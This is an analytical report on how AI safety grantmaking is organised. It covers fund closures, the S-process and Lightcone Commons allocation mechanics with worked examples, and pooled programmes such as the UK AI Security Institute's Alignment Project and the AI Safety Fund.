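Longview has run a private fund and a public one at the same time. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, the private fund paid 18 organisations an average of about $617,000 each between December 2024 and September 2025. Longview offers the report on those grants to people considering giving more than $100,000. Keeping the report private lets the fund support confidential or riskier projects, but it also prevents people who will never give that much, including most researchers in the field, from assessing the fund's choices.

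Longview is closing the public fund, which was open to anyone, because a public fund that covers several causes needs "sustained time and attention" and Longview is better placed to advise major donors, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. The decision is easy to understand because the fund's 2,171 donors supplied about 2% as much money as the more than $75 million Longview directed across all its causes in 2025. They also needed public reports and a donation system, which a few large donors can do without.

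### The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017–2026

The LTFF started in 2017, when few other funders made grants for AI safety. It specialised in small, early and speculative projects, often by individuals, and applicants didn't need an introduction. By the time it closed, it had made over 820 grants, averaging a little over $40,000.

In its early years the fund published unusually full explanations of its grants. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decision* (2019) lists each recipient, the amount and the reasons. One grant gave $40,000 to Shahar Avin, who was developing role-play exercises about the future of AI and wanted to hire a research assistant. The managers thought well of his earlier work, which readers could look up. They added that "multiple people we trust recommended that we fund him", but readers had no way to check those recommendations.

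Through 2024 the fund gave $5–6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants. For 2025 its public database shows 20 grants totaling $1.2 million. Some of the drop may be due to late record-keeping, since managers add grants months afterwards. Even if the database had missed half of the 2025 grants, the fund would have given less than half of what it used to. For 2026 the database shows $0.69 million, while a separate chart from EA Funds, the part of CEA that ran the LTFF, shows $1.52 million. The last written report covers the period to March 2024, so the public explanations stopped before the grants fell.

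### Why the fund closed

The August 2026 post about the fund's closure is a first-person account, apparently by Caleb Parikh, the fund's former lead. He stresses that the other managers may disagree with parts of it. He gives three reasons for the closure but doesn't say how much each one mattered.

The first concerns who should make grants. Parikh thinks the field lacks people who notice important ideas early and act on them more than it lacks time to read applications. He thinks full-time grantmakers rarely develop that ability because they spend too little time building organisations or doing technical work. The LTFF had therefore relied on people who did such work for most of the week and made grants part-time. But he also says grantmaking at CEA benefits greatly from dedicated staff, particularly for the many small grants that the LTFF handled.

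The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Parikh gives the example of Oliver Habryka, a manager who had just started Lightcone Commons.

The remaining reason was that CEA, the host, couldn't easily make some kinds of grants. Many of the grants that excited Parikh most were legally complicated for CEA because they went to individuals, for-profit companies, or work close to politics. Others put CEA's reputation at risk. He found himself shaping what he was "willing to consider" around what CEA could manage. He calls this a reasonable trade for CEA, but not one he wanted to make himself.

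Staffing looks like the main cause, since two of the three reasons are about how the managers wanted to spend their time. CEA's rules come second, and they made the staffing problem worse because the unusual grants took a disproportionate share of the managers' hours. None of the reasons concerns fundraising, and the fund still had $3.7 million, enough for about three years of grants at the 2025 rate.

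That still leaves the fall in 2025 unexplained. The post does not discuss it, and donations may have dropped that year as well. The managers' growing reluctance would fit the pattern, but it is a guess. (Even the question of who made the decision has two answers. The managers write that they decided to close the fund, while EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* attributes the choice to EA Funds. Both could be true if the managers wanted to leave and EA Funds preferred a fresh start.)

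### The Transformative AI Fund

Parikh argues against EA Funds hiring new managers and keeping the LTFF name, because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and a new team would have inherited a reputation it had not earned. More generally, a donor who gives because of a managed fund's past grants is relying on its current managers, who may leave.

The Transformative AI Fund, by contrast, has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new team says it is following the model of the Animal Welfare Fund, another EA Funds programme, whose growth it credits mainly to a full-time leader and the staff she hired. The fund supports new projects and organisations, and does not expect to make grants above about $1 million.

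The new fund is still hosted by CEA. Parikh describes his difficulty with CEA's limits as a matter of preference that the new fund does not inherit. But legally awkward grants, such as those to individuals and companies, are still within its scope, and having a different person propose them does not make them simpler. CEA is working on better procedures for these grants, and the fund's prospects depend partly on whether the procedures work. If Lundin handles ordinary applications quickly but the awkward ones still get stuck, CEA was a bigger part of the LTFF's trouble than the LTFF's closure post suggests.

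The fund has promised quarterly reports that break down its grants by size and subject and give examples, with the reasons for each. Grants that need privacy will appear only in the totals. The first report is due before the end of 2026. By 1 November none of the fund's grants had appeared in the public database, though no other EA Funds programme had entries for that quarter either.

### Humanity AI

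Humanity AI is a different kind of pool, whose donors are large institutions with their own grantmaking staff. Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, announced it on 14 October 2025 (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, 2025) and committed $500 million over five years. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes the purpose as giving ordinary people a stake in how AI develops, through work on democracy, education, labour, the arts and security. Little of this work is technical AI safety research.

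The foundations have also kept more control than Zhang's donors have. Omidyar Network, one of the ten, explains that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors acts as fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends a project its legal status and administration. Rockefeller manages the pooled fund and hires a small staff under an executive director. The NonProfit Times' *10 Funders, $500 Million Targeting AI and Humanity* reports that each foundation also makes grants from its own budget in line with the initiative. The $500 million therefore appears to cover both kinds of giving, and the pooled fund itself may be much smaller.

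The pool made its first grants in May 2026, seven months after the announcement. According to Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (2026), nine organisations received $8 million, and an open call for another $10 million was to follow that summer. That is slow compared with a fund like Zhang's, but this pool first had to set up a shared structure for ten institutions.

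### What outsiders can check

Delegating to fund managers saves donors a lot of work. If each of the Emerging Challenges Fund's 2,171 donors in 2025 had spent an hour on research, together they would have used more than a working year to place $1.5 million, and most would have learned very little. Longview's staff made six grants with the money. Specialists also hear about projects that have no publicity. The Transformative AI Fund makes this argument in its launch post to attract donors, but it is still convincing for people who give a few hundred dollars.

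It is hard to know whether the specialists are any good. The most serious public attempt to find out is Townsend's (2023) *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, written for Giving What We Can. Longview gave him its internal procedures and nearly complete reasoning for several grants. He concluded that the process was solid and worked as intended in the cases he saw, and Giving What We Can recommended the fund.

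Townsend acknowledged that the team could spend only about 10 researcher-days on each organisation, including planning, and that Giving What We Can had itself started the fund and written its public reports until partway through the evaluation. He saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then left unfunded, so he had little evidence on whether it turned down the right ones. He also saw no detailed examples of how Longview coordinated with other funders, although many of the fund's grants were likely to displace other funding. He found no clear reason to prefer either the Emerging Challenges Fund or the LTFF, so Giving What We Can split its money equally between them.

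Even that much scrutiny was hard to arrange three years later. In 2026 Giving What We Can approached eight possible evaluators and funds working on catastrophic risks, but only Longview's fund for nuclear weapons policy was available and ready. Giving What We Can still generally regards pooled funds with specialist managers as the best option for donors in this area, as its *Effective Altruism Funds* explains, but it has no currently evaluated AI safety fund to offer them.

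The two funds that opened themselves to outside evaluation in 2023 and published the most about their grants are both closing, while private pools that have larger budgets and publish much less continue to operate. The managers of the closing funds give other reasons, so the closures can't be attributed to openness. But writing public reports and dealing with small donors take staff time, and a manager with a dozen wealthy backers can avoid both.

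Publishing a short list of grants need not take much time, though. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, lists the recipient, amount and purpose of five grants worth about $1.16 million in total. One paid Apart Research $200,000 to test, before the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, whether AI models manipulate people. Anyone can now ask whether Apart delivered the tests in time, but outsiders don't know enough about most of the Tactical Opportunities Fund's grants to ask a similar question. Large donors could change this by requiring the fund, as a condition of their next gift, to publish an itemised list after a delay, with confidential grants left out.

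## How do the S-process and Lightcone Commons share the cost of grants?

The S-process is for donors who want help choosing grants but, unlike donors to a managed fund, want to make the final decision themselves. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, and the S stands for simulation. Evaluators and funders meet several times during a round and work in a shared app that shows which grants would result if a funder trusted one evaluator more and another less. Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in July 2026, uses the same basic method and is open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year.

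### From value curves to grants

Evaluators in the S-process draw a marginal value function for each applicant rather than proposing a grant size. This curve shows how much good they think the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curves normally slope downwards, since most groups spend their first money on what they need most.

Suppose an evaluator draws curves for two projects. Alpha's starts at 10 and falls in a straight line to 0 at $500,000. Beta's starts at 6 and falls in a straight line to 0 at $300,000. The software gives each next dollar to the project whose curve is higher, so Alpha gets the first $200,000, which brings its curve down to 6, the same as Beta's. The two projects then split any further money equally, because both curves fall by 1 for every $50,000.

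If the budget is $400,000 and a and b are the grants to Alpha and Beta in thousands of dollars, then a + b = 400 and 10 − a/50 = 6 − b/50. The second equation simplifies to a − b = 200, so Alpha gets $300,000 and Beta gets $100,000, and the next dollar is worth 4 at either project. The total value is the area under the two curves, or 2,600 units. Splitting the money equally or giving it all to Alpha would produce only 2,400.

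| Budget | Alpha | Beta | Value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 | 6 |
| $400,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | 4 |
| $600,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | 2 |
| $800,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | 0 |

The evaluator draws the curves once and they work for any budget, which is useful because funders settle the budget last. After its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund used the curves to identify the grants that evaluators would have recommended beyond what Tallinn was paying for. It published them in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) so that other donors could consider them.

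The units are comparable only within one evaluator's own set of curves. If an evaluator doubles the height of every curve, the grants stay the same, so evaluators gain nothing by scoring everything higher.

### Combining several evaluators

The funder draws the same sort of curve for each evaluator, showing how the value of following that evaluator's advice falls as they allocate more money. The algorithm then takes the evaluators in turn, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes, and uses each evaluator's curves to allocate the next part of their budget.

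Taking turns keeps evaluators from giving too much to a project they both favour. Suppose a second evaluator draws the same curve for Alpha, has no interest in Beta, and values a third project, Gamma, exactly as the first evaluator values Beta. Each has $200,000. If they decided separately, both would give everything to Alpha, and its last dollars would be worth 2 to each of them. If they take turns, each can account for what the other has already given Alpha. Alpha ends up with about $267,000 and Beta and Gamma with about $67,000 each, and the next dollar is worth about 4.7 at all three.

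The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides its evaluators into three groups (the Main, Freedom and Fairness Tracks) and adds an artificial evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone else's. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows why the average is useful. FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the average, while no track gave it more than $170,000. A research group called Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems got $1,002,000 of its $1,014,000 from the three people on the Freedom Track and nothing from the average.

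The most likely explanation is that many evaluators thought FAR.AI was good but didn't rank it near the top, while the other group had one or two strong supporters. A committee that voted on each grant would probably have treated FAR.AI well and might have given the other group nothing.

### Lightcone's splitting rule

On Lightcone Commons, each funder and evaluator enters a funding order, which lists what to fund first, up to what amount, and what to fund next. The evaluator in the first example would enter $200,000 for Alpha, then equal amounts for Alpha and Beta until Alpha reaches $500,000 and Beta reaches $300,000. Funders can include evaluators as well as projects in their orders, or choose all the projects themselves.

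If two funders want to support the same project, they split the amount they both want it to receive in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose funder A brings $6 million to the round and funder B brings $3 million. A wants a project to receive up to $100,000, and B wants it to receive up to $150,000. A pays two thirds of the first $100,000, or $66,667, and B pays the other $33,333. Only B wants to fund the next $50,000, so B covers all of it and pays $83,333 in total. Two funders who rely on the same evaluator split that evaluator's budget in the same way.

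Funders can read every application and almost all the evaluations before committing anything. *Lightcone Commons*, the launch post, estimates that a funder who brings a trusted evaluator could decide in 2 to 3 hours, one who has to work out which evaluators to trust would need about 10 hours, and one who picks projects directly would need about 50 hours.

Whenever a funder changes a budget or an order, the others can respond, and the round ends only when everyone has approved their own list of grants. The funders then lock in the amounts and have two months to pay. *Lightcone Commons* threatens a permanent ban for funders who don't pay.

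Nobody can veto another funder's grant. Lightcone may decline to handle a particular payment, but the funder can still send the money directly. Fees are added on top of the grant, with 2% going to the evaluators who recommended it and 3% to the platform. The two funders of the $150,000 project would therefore pay up to another $7,500. Funders who move large amounts pay lower fees.

### Saving money by keeping quiet

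The splitting rule applies only to the support that funders declare. The table below shows what happens to the same project if one funder declares something different.

| What the funders do | A pays | B pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both declare what they want | $66,667 | $83,333 | $150,000 |
| A leaves the project off its list | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| B leaves the project off its list | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
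| A brings only $3m to the round | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |

If A is confident that B will stay, A can declare no support for the project and save $66,667, and the project still gets its $150,000. B can't do this without cutting the project's funding by a third. A can also take the less conspicuous step of bringing half its money to the round and granting the rest privately, which lowers its share by $16,667. The rule divides declared support fairly, but funders can still free-ride by declaring less support than they feel.

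How much A gains by hiding its support depends on how much its preferences differ from B's. If they have identical lists and both spend everything, A gains nothing, because B runs out of money sooner and A has to cover the projects that B would have helped fund. A does gain when it has a favourite project that B doesn't care about.

The evaluators who share Alpha are in that position. If the second evaluator leaves Alpha off, the first spends all $200,000 on it, the second gives $200,000 to Gamma, and Beta gets nothing. The outcome is then worth about 4% more by the second evaluator's own curves (2,400 instead of 2,311) and nearly a third less by the first evaluator's.

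One of Lightcone's evaluators concedes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the system somewhat, but argues that everyone would notice. That seems right for evaluators, since one who praises Alpha in writing and then leaves it off will have to explain why. But a funder who leaves it off may just not like it, and doesn't owe anyone a reason. Openness can even help a free-rider, since the platform lets A simulate how the funders would split the cost of each grant and check that B is willing to pay.

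The final lock-in should still prevent the worst outcome of the two-funder game, where both funders wait and the project gets nothing. On Lightcone Commons, both would see that the project had no money before approving their lists, and either could fund it. They could still argue over who pays, perhaps without settling it, as each responds to the other's changes. Habryka would then try to broker a compromise or remove a funder from the round, though he thinks this is very unlikely.

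### Tallinn's conditional $10 million

Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round on the condition that the other funders together matched it. The tentative list at launch came to about $14.3 million without him, including $5 million from Moskovitz. On those figures, Moskovitz was the only other funder whose withdrawal alone would have made Tallinn's offer lapse. The round would then have shrunk from about $24.3 million to about $9.3 million.

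The condition therefore gave Moskovitz a strong reason to stay, and it would have mattered to everyone if pledges had been lower. It is less clear how much extra money the condition secured, because Tallinn could have given his $10 million through SFF instead. The condition also doesn't prevent free-riding on particular projects, since a funder can commit a full budget to the round and still leave out a project that it and other funders favour.

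### The 2026 rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants in its 2026 main round, compared with a forecast of $14–28 million. The year before, it recommended $34.33 million in 88 grants. The average grant rose by about 40%, to $549,000. SFF lists two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, for a round in the second half of 2023, although Manifund describes the 2026 round as SFF's first for more than one funder.

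More than half of the roughly 200 applications in the 2026 round received funding, but nearly all of the applications had already passed a first test by winning a speculation grant.

The split between tracks missed the forecast by more than the total did. SFF expected the Freedom Track to distribute $2–4 million, but it distributed $31.22 million, almost half of the round. The Main Track distributed $13.49 million, the Fairness Track $8.02 million and the artificial average $10.40 million, according to Manifund. The Freedom Track had also exceeded its forecast in 2025, when it distributed $13.99 million. SFF noted that year that evaluators often chose projects from outside their own track, so these totals mostly reflect how much the funders trusted each track's evaluators and are a poor measure of how much SFF spent on freedom work.

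The forecasts in April would have badly misled an applicant who relied on them. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by an evaluator in the 2026 round, says that even the evaluators had little idea how much each applicant would get, because the funders set the total and the weights at the very end. Better software won't remove this uncertainty, which comes from letting funders make the final decision.

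Lightcone's first round also outgrew its forecast, and Lightcone expects it to reach about $45 million. It includes a $275,000 grant to the prediction-market company Manifold Markets. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were final and published a report about them on its site. The second round is due to close in mid-December. Lightcone originally planned a round every three months and now aims for one a month.

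Other programmes have started to take applications through the platform. One is the Epistemics Fund, which the organisation Ought sponsors. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, the fund's applicants also enter the standard round, so funders who don't know about the fund can help pay for the same projects. Another is the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. It ran its first round by email, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, and is moving to Lightcone for its second.

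### What an evaluator criticised, and how the organisers replied

SFF told its 2026 evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the critic found that the compulsory tasks alone took much longer. The 50 required evaluations would fill all 30 hours at 36 minutes each. The critic doesn't recall reading any application in full, and reports that evaluators often used AI summaries. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, a four-time evaluator describes regularly spending more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still feeling "starved for time". Evaluators also have a reason to work longer than SFF asks, because those who put in more time tend to direct more money.

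Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs SFF's programmes, replied that the number of proposals had grown from about 120 to about 200. It said the required work was the same as in 2025, apart from skimming the extra 80. This explains the increase but doesn't show that 30 hours is enough.

The critic also thinks the long application form puts off promising applicants. SFC replied that a shorter one would attract more careless proposals. One commenter, who was used to the US National Institutes of Health, where applications can run to over 100 pages, found SFF's form easy in comparison.

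Lightcone's application form has four required sections, and evaluators can ignore any application outside their field. Staff read each application when it arrives and add star ratings and subject tags. This saves the evaluators a lot of time, but a reader commented under the launch post that it could also give the staff influence over which projects get noticed.

The critic also said that the software had many bugs and regularly deleted people's changes. SFC checked its edit log and found that one of the critic's notes had reverted to an older version and three had lost text. It offered to help restore them. A bug that made the skimming task impossible to finish had affected three proposals, and SFC fixed it within a day of hearing about it. The lasting damage looks small, though SFC admitted that its software isn't consistently as good as it should be.

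Curves that misstate an evaluator's views are a more serious problem, because people may not notice them. The critic describes an experienced evaluator whose curves all reached zero by $1.7 million, as if no applicant could make good use of more. When the critic objected, the evaluator raised some of the curves. Another participant in the round, who thought the example might be about them, replied that the curves had made more sense in context but endorsed the rest of the critique.

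Such a mistake can do little harm. Suppose the evaluator of Alpha and Beta draws Alpha's curve so that it reaches zero at $250,000 instead of $500,000. With a budget of $400,000, the software gives each project $200,000. By the evaluator's real views, this split is worth 2,400 units instead of 2,600, a loss of about 8%.

Matching pledges add to the confusion. SFF can promise a project some money on the condition that other donors give too, for example a dollar for every dollar from outside. In 2025 these pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.33 million, and the algorithm boosted the scores of applicants who accepted them. The critic suspects that several evaluators left the pledge settings at their defaults, and says SFF explained the details only at the end.

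Lightcone has dropped the boost and lets evaluators judge what a pledge is worth, which leaves some cases unsettled. A commenter asked whether a Coefficient Giving grant could unlock a matching pledge that Moskovitz makes through Lightcone, when both come from the same fortune. Habryka replied that he doesn't really expect people to apply for matching grants.

SFF's new eligibility rules, partly meant to limit grants for advocacy, caused the most trouble. The critic warned in the summer that the rules were wasting evaluators' time and creating uncertainty. In September SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. SFC had consulted a panel of outside organisations on disputed proposals, and it did not process some of the grants that evaluators had recommended.

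The remaining complaint, from another essay by a former SFF evaluator, *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, is that SFF has no institutional knowledge because it starts again each year with a new group. A reply from the organisers' side called this an overstatement. Between 3 and 6 of the 6 to 12 evaluators usually return, and SFC's paid staff and the 30 to 40 direct grantors who assess proposals before the round stay from year to year. The correction is fair, but it doesn't answer the essay's narrower point that nobody is responsible for following a particular applicant from one year to the next.

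The critic still judged SFF's funding decisions "moderately good", probably achieving over half of what a better system could with the same budget. The critic ends the post by hoping that SFF's funders will move to Habryka's platform if it turns out to be much better.

### Compared with a foundation that has permanent staff

A foundation's staff have far more time for each dollar granted. At the official 30 hours each, SFF's twelve evaluators worked 360 hours on $63 million, or one hour for every $175,000. If they worked three times as long, it was one hour for every $58,000. Coefficient Giving has 43 people on its AI-focused grant teams. If each works 1,800 hours a year, that is about one hour for every $5,300 of the $409 million its two funds granted in 2025.

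The comparison is rough because it leaves out SFF's direct grantors and counts everything that Coefficient's teams do, including searching for projects and advising grantees. But an SFF evaluator with 30 hours for 200 applications can't spend a month on one organisation, as a Coefficient grantmaker can.

A foundation with permanent staff can also influence what a grantee does, by making funding conditional on the grantee starting or stopping an activity, or by saying what it is likely to support next year. An S-process evaluator can usually only say what they would like the grantee to do, because the grantee cannot know whether that evaluator will have any money to direct in the next round.

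Foundations can also decide that a project should exist and then look for people to run it. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, asks founders to start AI safety organisations from a list of ideas and offers between $200,000 and more than $200 million, depending on the stage. A commenter on *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* pointed out that someone who evaluates grants for three months and then returns to another job can't do this.

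Another commenter, who has tried it for research on human reproductive genetics, wrote that each such grant takes at least days of work, and more often weeks or months. Without a reliable budget, much of that effort may be wasted. Direct grantors can fill part of the gap, but those at SFF have budgets of only about $400,000 to $500,000 each. Lightcone's evaluators can recommend projects that never applied, but they can't promise them money.

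Habryka's main argument for the S-process is that its evaluators criticise one another. He argues that a foundation's staff share a reputation, so they have a reason to present a united front to their funder. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* argues instead that S-process evaluators are likely to tell funders what they want to hear, because they compete for the funders' trust.

Lightcone's fee gives them another reason to do so. If its fifteen evaluators directed equal shares of the $45 million, each would direct $3 million and earn $60,000 at the full 2%. An evaluator who advises funders to keep their money because this year's applicants are weak earns nothing for that advice.

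Some evidence supports Habryka. An SFF evaluator published a detailed attack on the process before the funders had made their decisions, and a commenter couldn't recall anyone at a foundation doing the same. But another evaluator in the round reported that SFF had suggested not writing about the issue that worried them most until SFF had settled its policy in September.

Habryka thinks an S-process can do much better than Coefficient at retaining institutional memory, though he calls this "pretty unproven". Lightcone is designed for evaluators who stay for multiple rounds. They spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and then 20 to 30 hours a round updating an existing list, and in later rounds they can read colleagues' past comments on an applicant. This would preserve much of what evaluators learn, but it would not make anyone responsible for a particular grantee.

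The S-process looks best suited to organisations with a record that outsiders can judge in an hour or two, and to unusual projects that one well-informed person is willing to champion. Starting a new institution, or attaching multi-year conditions to a grant, requires people who will still be in their jobs when problems appear.

Donors can combine these arrangements. A foundation can join Lightcone as a funder, bring its own staff as evaluators and import proposals it is already considering. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund joined the first round as a funder with about $2 million. Coefficient could do something similar for projects it likes but doesn't want to pay for alone. Its staff would bring years of knowledge about applicants that most of the platform's evaluators lack, and they could restrict their most sensitive notes to selected readers.

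## What happens when governments, companies and foundations fund one programme together?

Several AI safety programmes combine money from governments, companies and foundations under one name. Researchers can reach many funders with one application, and may get resources that a foundation alone seldom has, such as a cloud company's computing time. But most of the funders seem to keep control of their own money. Each programme also relies on one organisation to run it, and having many funders does little to protect the programme if that organisation closes or changes its plans.

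| | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund | Multi-agent safety call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | July 2025 | October 2023 | 2026 |
| Size | Over £27m | Over $10m | Up to $10m |
| Backers | 16, including three governments' AI safety institutes and four technology companies | Four AI companies, three foundations and Jaan Tallinn | Google DeepMind, Google.org, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, Cooperative AI Foundation |
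| Run by | UK AI Security Institute | Meridian Institute, then the Frontier Model Forum | Schmidt Sciences |
| Who holds the money | At least some funders hold their own | The fund's manager, apparently | Each funder, apparently |
| Results | 60 grants announced in February 2026 | Two rounds, the second with 11 grantees | No awards found by 1 November 2026 |

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a research body in the British government's science and technology department, launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 to fund research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The project began with over £15 million (about $20 million) and ten backers, including the institute, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That was a large sum for this kind of work. Coefficient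 Giving spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

Six more backers joined in February 2026, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI safety institute, and the total rose to over £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* names the other backers but not the amounts they gave. One of the six, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, is itself a pool, so its donors' money passes through two funds before it reaches researchers.

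The Alignment Project works more like a joint call for proposals, though the UK AI Security Institute calls it a global fund. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), each grantee's institution signs an agreement with "the funder(s)", and only some of the funders accept companies as applicants. Instead of a grant, a company may be offered venture capital in exchange for a share of the business.

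Canada's contribution is the clearest example of a funder keeping its money separate within a joint programme. The Canadian AI Safety Institute offered up to $1 million, reserved for Canadian research, through CIFAR, a research charity that Canadian governments support (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). CIFAR then funded four projects under its own programme. Each grant is $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The first year costs $660,000, and extending all four projects at the same rate would bring the total to $1.32 million, which is more than Canada offered.

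Applicants to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project first sent a short form with up to 1,200 words on the problem, the planned results and the budget. Researchers at the institute, called research sponsors, reviewed these forms and then worked with each shortlisted team for about four weeks on a full proposal. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, so that sponsors couldn't argue for projects they had helped to write, and a selection board made the decisions. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria, but it doesn't explain what happens when a funder and the panel disagree.

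The UK AI Security Institute lists seven outside experts who guide the project's research focus. One of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants. The institute promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and advising on research focus is different from choosing grants, but the institute could settle any doubt by publishing who stepped aside from which decisions.

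The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. This is a considerate way to run a competitive call, because the roughly 700 applicants rejected at the first stage had written only the short form, and more than half of those who wrote a full proposal received funding.

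The winners come from eight countries and work in unusually varied fields. LawZero is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Many of these people would probably not hear about a small AI safety fund, and a government call with famous backers is probably more likely to reach them.

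**How long it took.** The institute published an ambitious timetable, and the public announcement came three months after the planned decisions.

| Step | Planned date | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 30 July 2025 | On time |
| Short applications due | 10 September | Over 800 received |
| Shortlist | 17 September | 101 proposals |
| Full proposals due | 15 October | Date of decisions not published |
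| Decisions | 5–19 November | 60 grants announced on 19 February 2026 |
| Work begins | Within about four weeks of receiving an agreement | No dates published |

The institute planned to finish screening in one week. Eight hundred forms of up to 1,200 words could total nearly a million words, so either a large team must have shared the reading or screening took longer than planned.

The planned decision time was eight to ten weeks from the first deadline. If applicants heard only when the public did, the decision took about 23 weeks. Some may well have heard in November, since the institute could have approved a first group then and added others when more money arrived. OpenAI said its grant would increase the number of projects funded in the round already under way, which fits this explanation.

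Payment adds more time because the institute pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has done the work and reported on it. A team that received its agreement in November, took the two weeks allowed for signing and started two weeks later could expect its first payment in January at the earliest. On the same schedule, a team that received its agreement in late February could expect its first payment in late April at the earliest, almost nine months after the launch.

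Payment in arrears also means that the grantee has to spend its own money first. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average award was about £450,000. Spread over a year, that is £37,500 a month, and the institution has to cover at least one month before it is reimbursed. A university can usually manage this, but a nonprofit with small reserves may not be able to. The institute may make one advance payment, but only in exceptional circumstances.

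Hiring was another difficulty. At a webinar in August 2025, a questioner pointed out that starting two weeks after a decision left no time to recruit researchers, and that hiring late would use up part of a short project. The institute answered that teams could include recruitment in their timetables and start later if they had to. This helped, but it means that a new researcher can begin work several months after the award.

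The institute's funding agreement is typically not negotiable, and it ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. Companies that had received more than £315,000 in certain public subsidies over three years could be ineligible, though that limit usually does not apply to charities and universities. A coalition can reduce the effect of such rules if another member is free to pay. Venture investors gave the Alignment Project one way to support companies that British subsidy law might exclude.

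Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud company, promised up to £5 million in computing credits, which researchers can use to rent its machines. The credits are valuable for experiments that train or test large models, which a small research group would struggle to pay for itself. They are much less useful to an economist working on theory, and research groups can't pay salaries with them.

It isn't clear whether the £15 million announced at the launch includes the £5 million in computing credits. Davidson describes the credits as additional, while the British announcement lists them alongside grants and venture capital as support the project offers. If the £15 million included all the credits, about £10 million was available at launch for salaries and other costs. Donors comparing this programme with an ordinary fund should count the credits separately, valued at what grantees would have spent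 on computing anyway.

OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant does not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, but pays for more projects that had already passed expert review. At the average award, £5.6 million would fund about 12 projects.

The statement is believable for the first round. Full proposals were due four months before OpenAI announced its grant, so the company had little chance to shape them unless it was involved long before the announcement. Renaissance Philanthropy, another backer, helps administer the grant, which puts some distance between the company and the researchers.

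A later round would be harder to insulate from OpenAI's influence. The institute would know in advance that a fifth of its budget depended on OpenAI, and it could avoid topics that might upset the company even if nobody asked it to. Outsiders could check the first-round claim if the institute published the panel's ranking and showed which projects OpenAI's money supported. The institute could publish the same information for every corporate backer.

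In February 2026, the government and the UK AI Security Institute both promised a second round for that summer. By mid-August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The notice mentions other academic grant programmes to come but gives no reason for the change.

The institute provided the application portal, the research sponsors and much of the reviewing. To hold a round without it, the other fifteen backers would have needed another organisation to build these from nothing. The institute had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for a future round, and those who planned on one in 2026 had to look for funding elsewhere.

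It is a pity that 41 shortlisted teams missed out, since each had a full proposal that specialists had helped to improve. With the teams' permission, the institute could pass those proposals to other funders, much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 published further grants that its evaluators favoured. At almost no cost, a funder would get a list of candidates who had already passed a selection round that rejected seven in eight.

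### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund looks more like a true pool. Its backers from October 2023 were Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, and the four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI). The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives their total as more than $10 million but doesn't break it down by funder. The fund is small given how rich its backers are. Coefficient reportedly made a grant nearly three times as large to FAR.AI in 2025.

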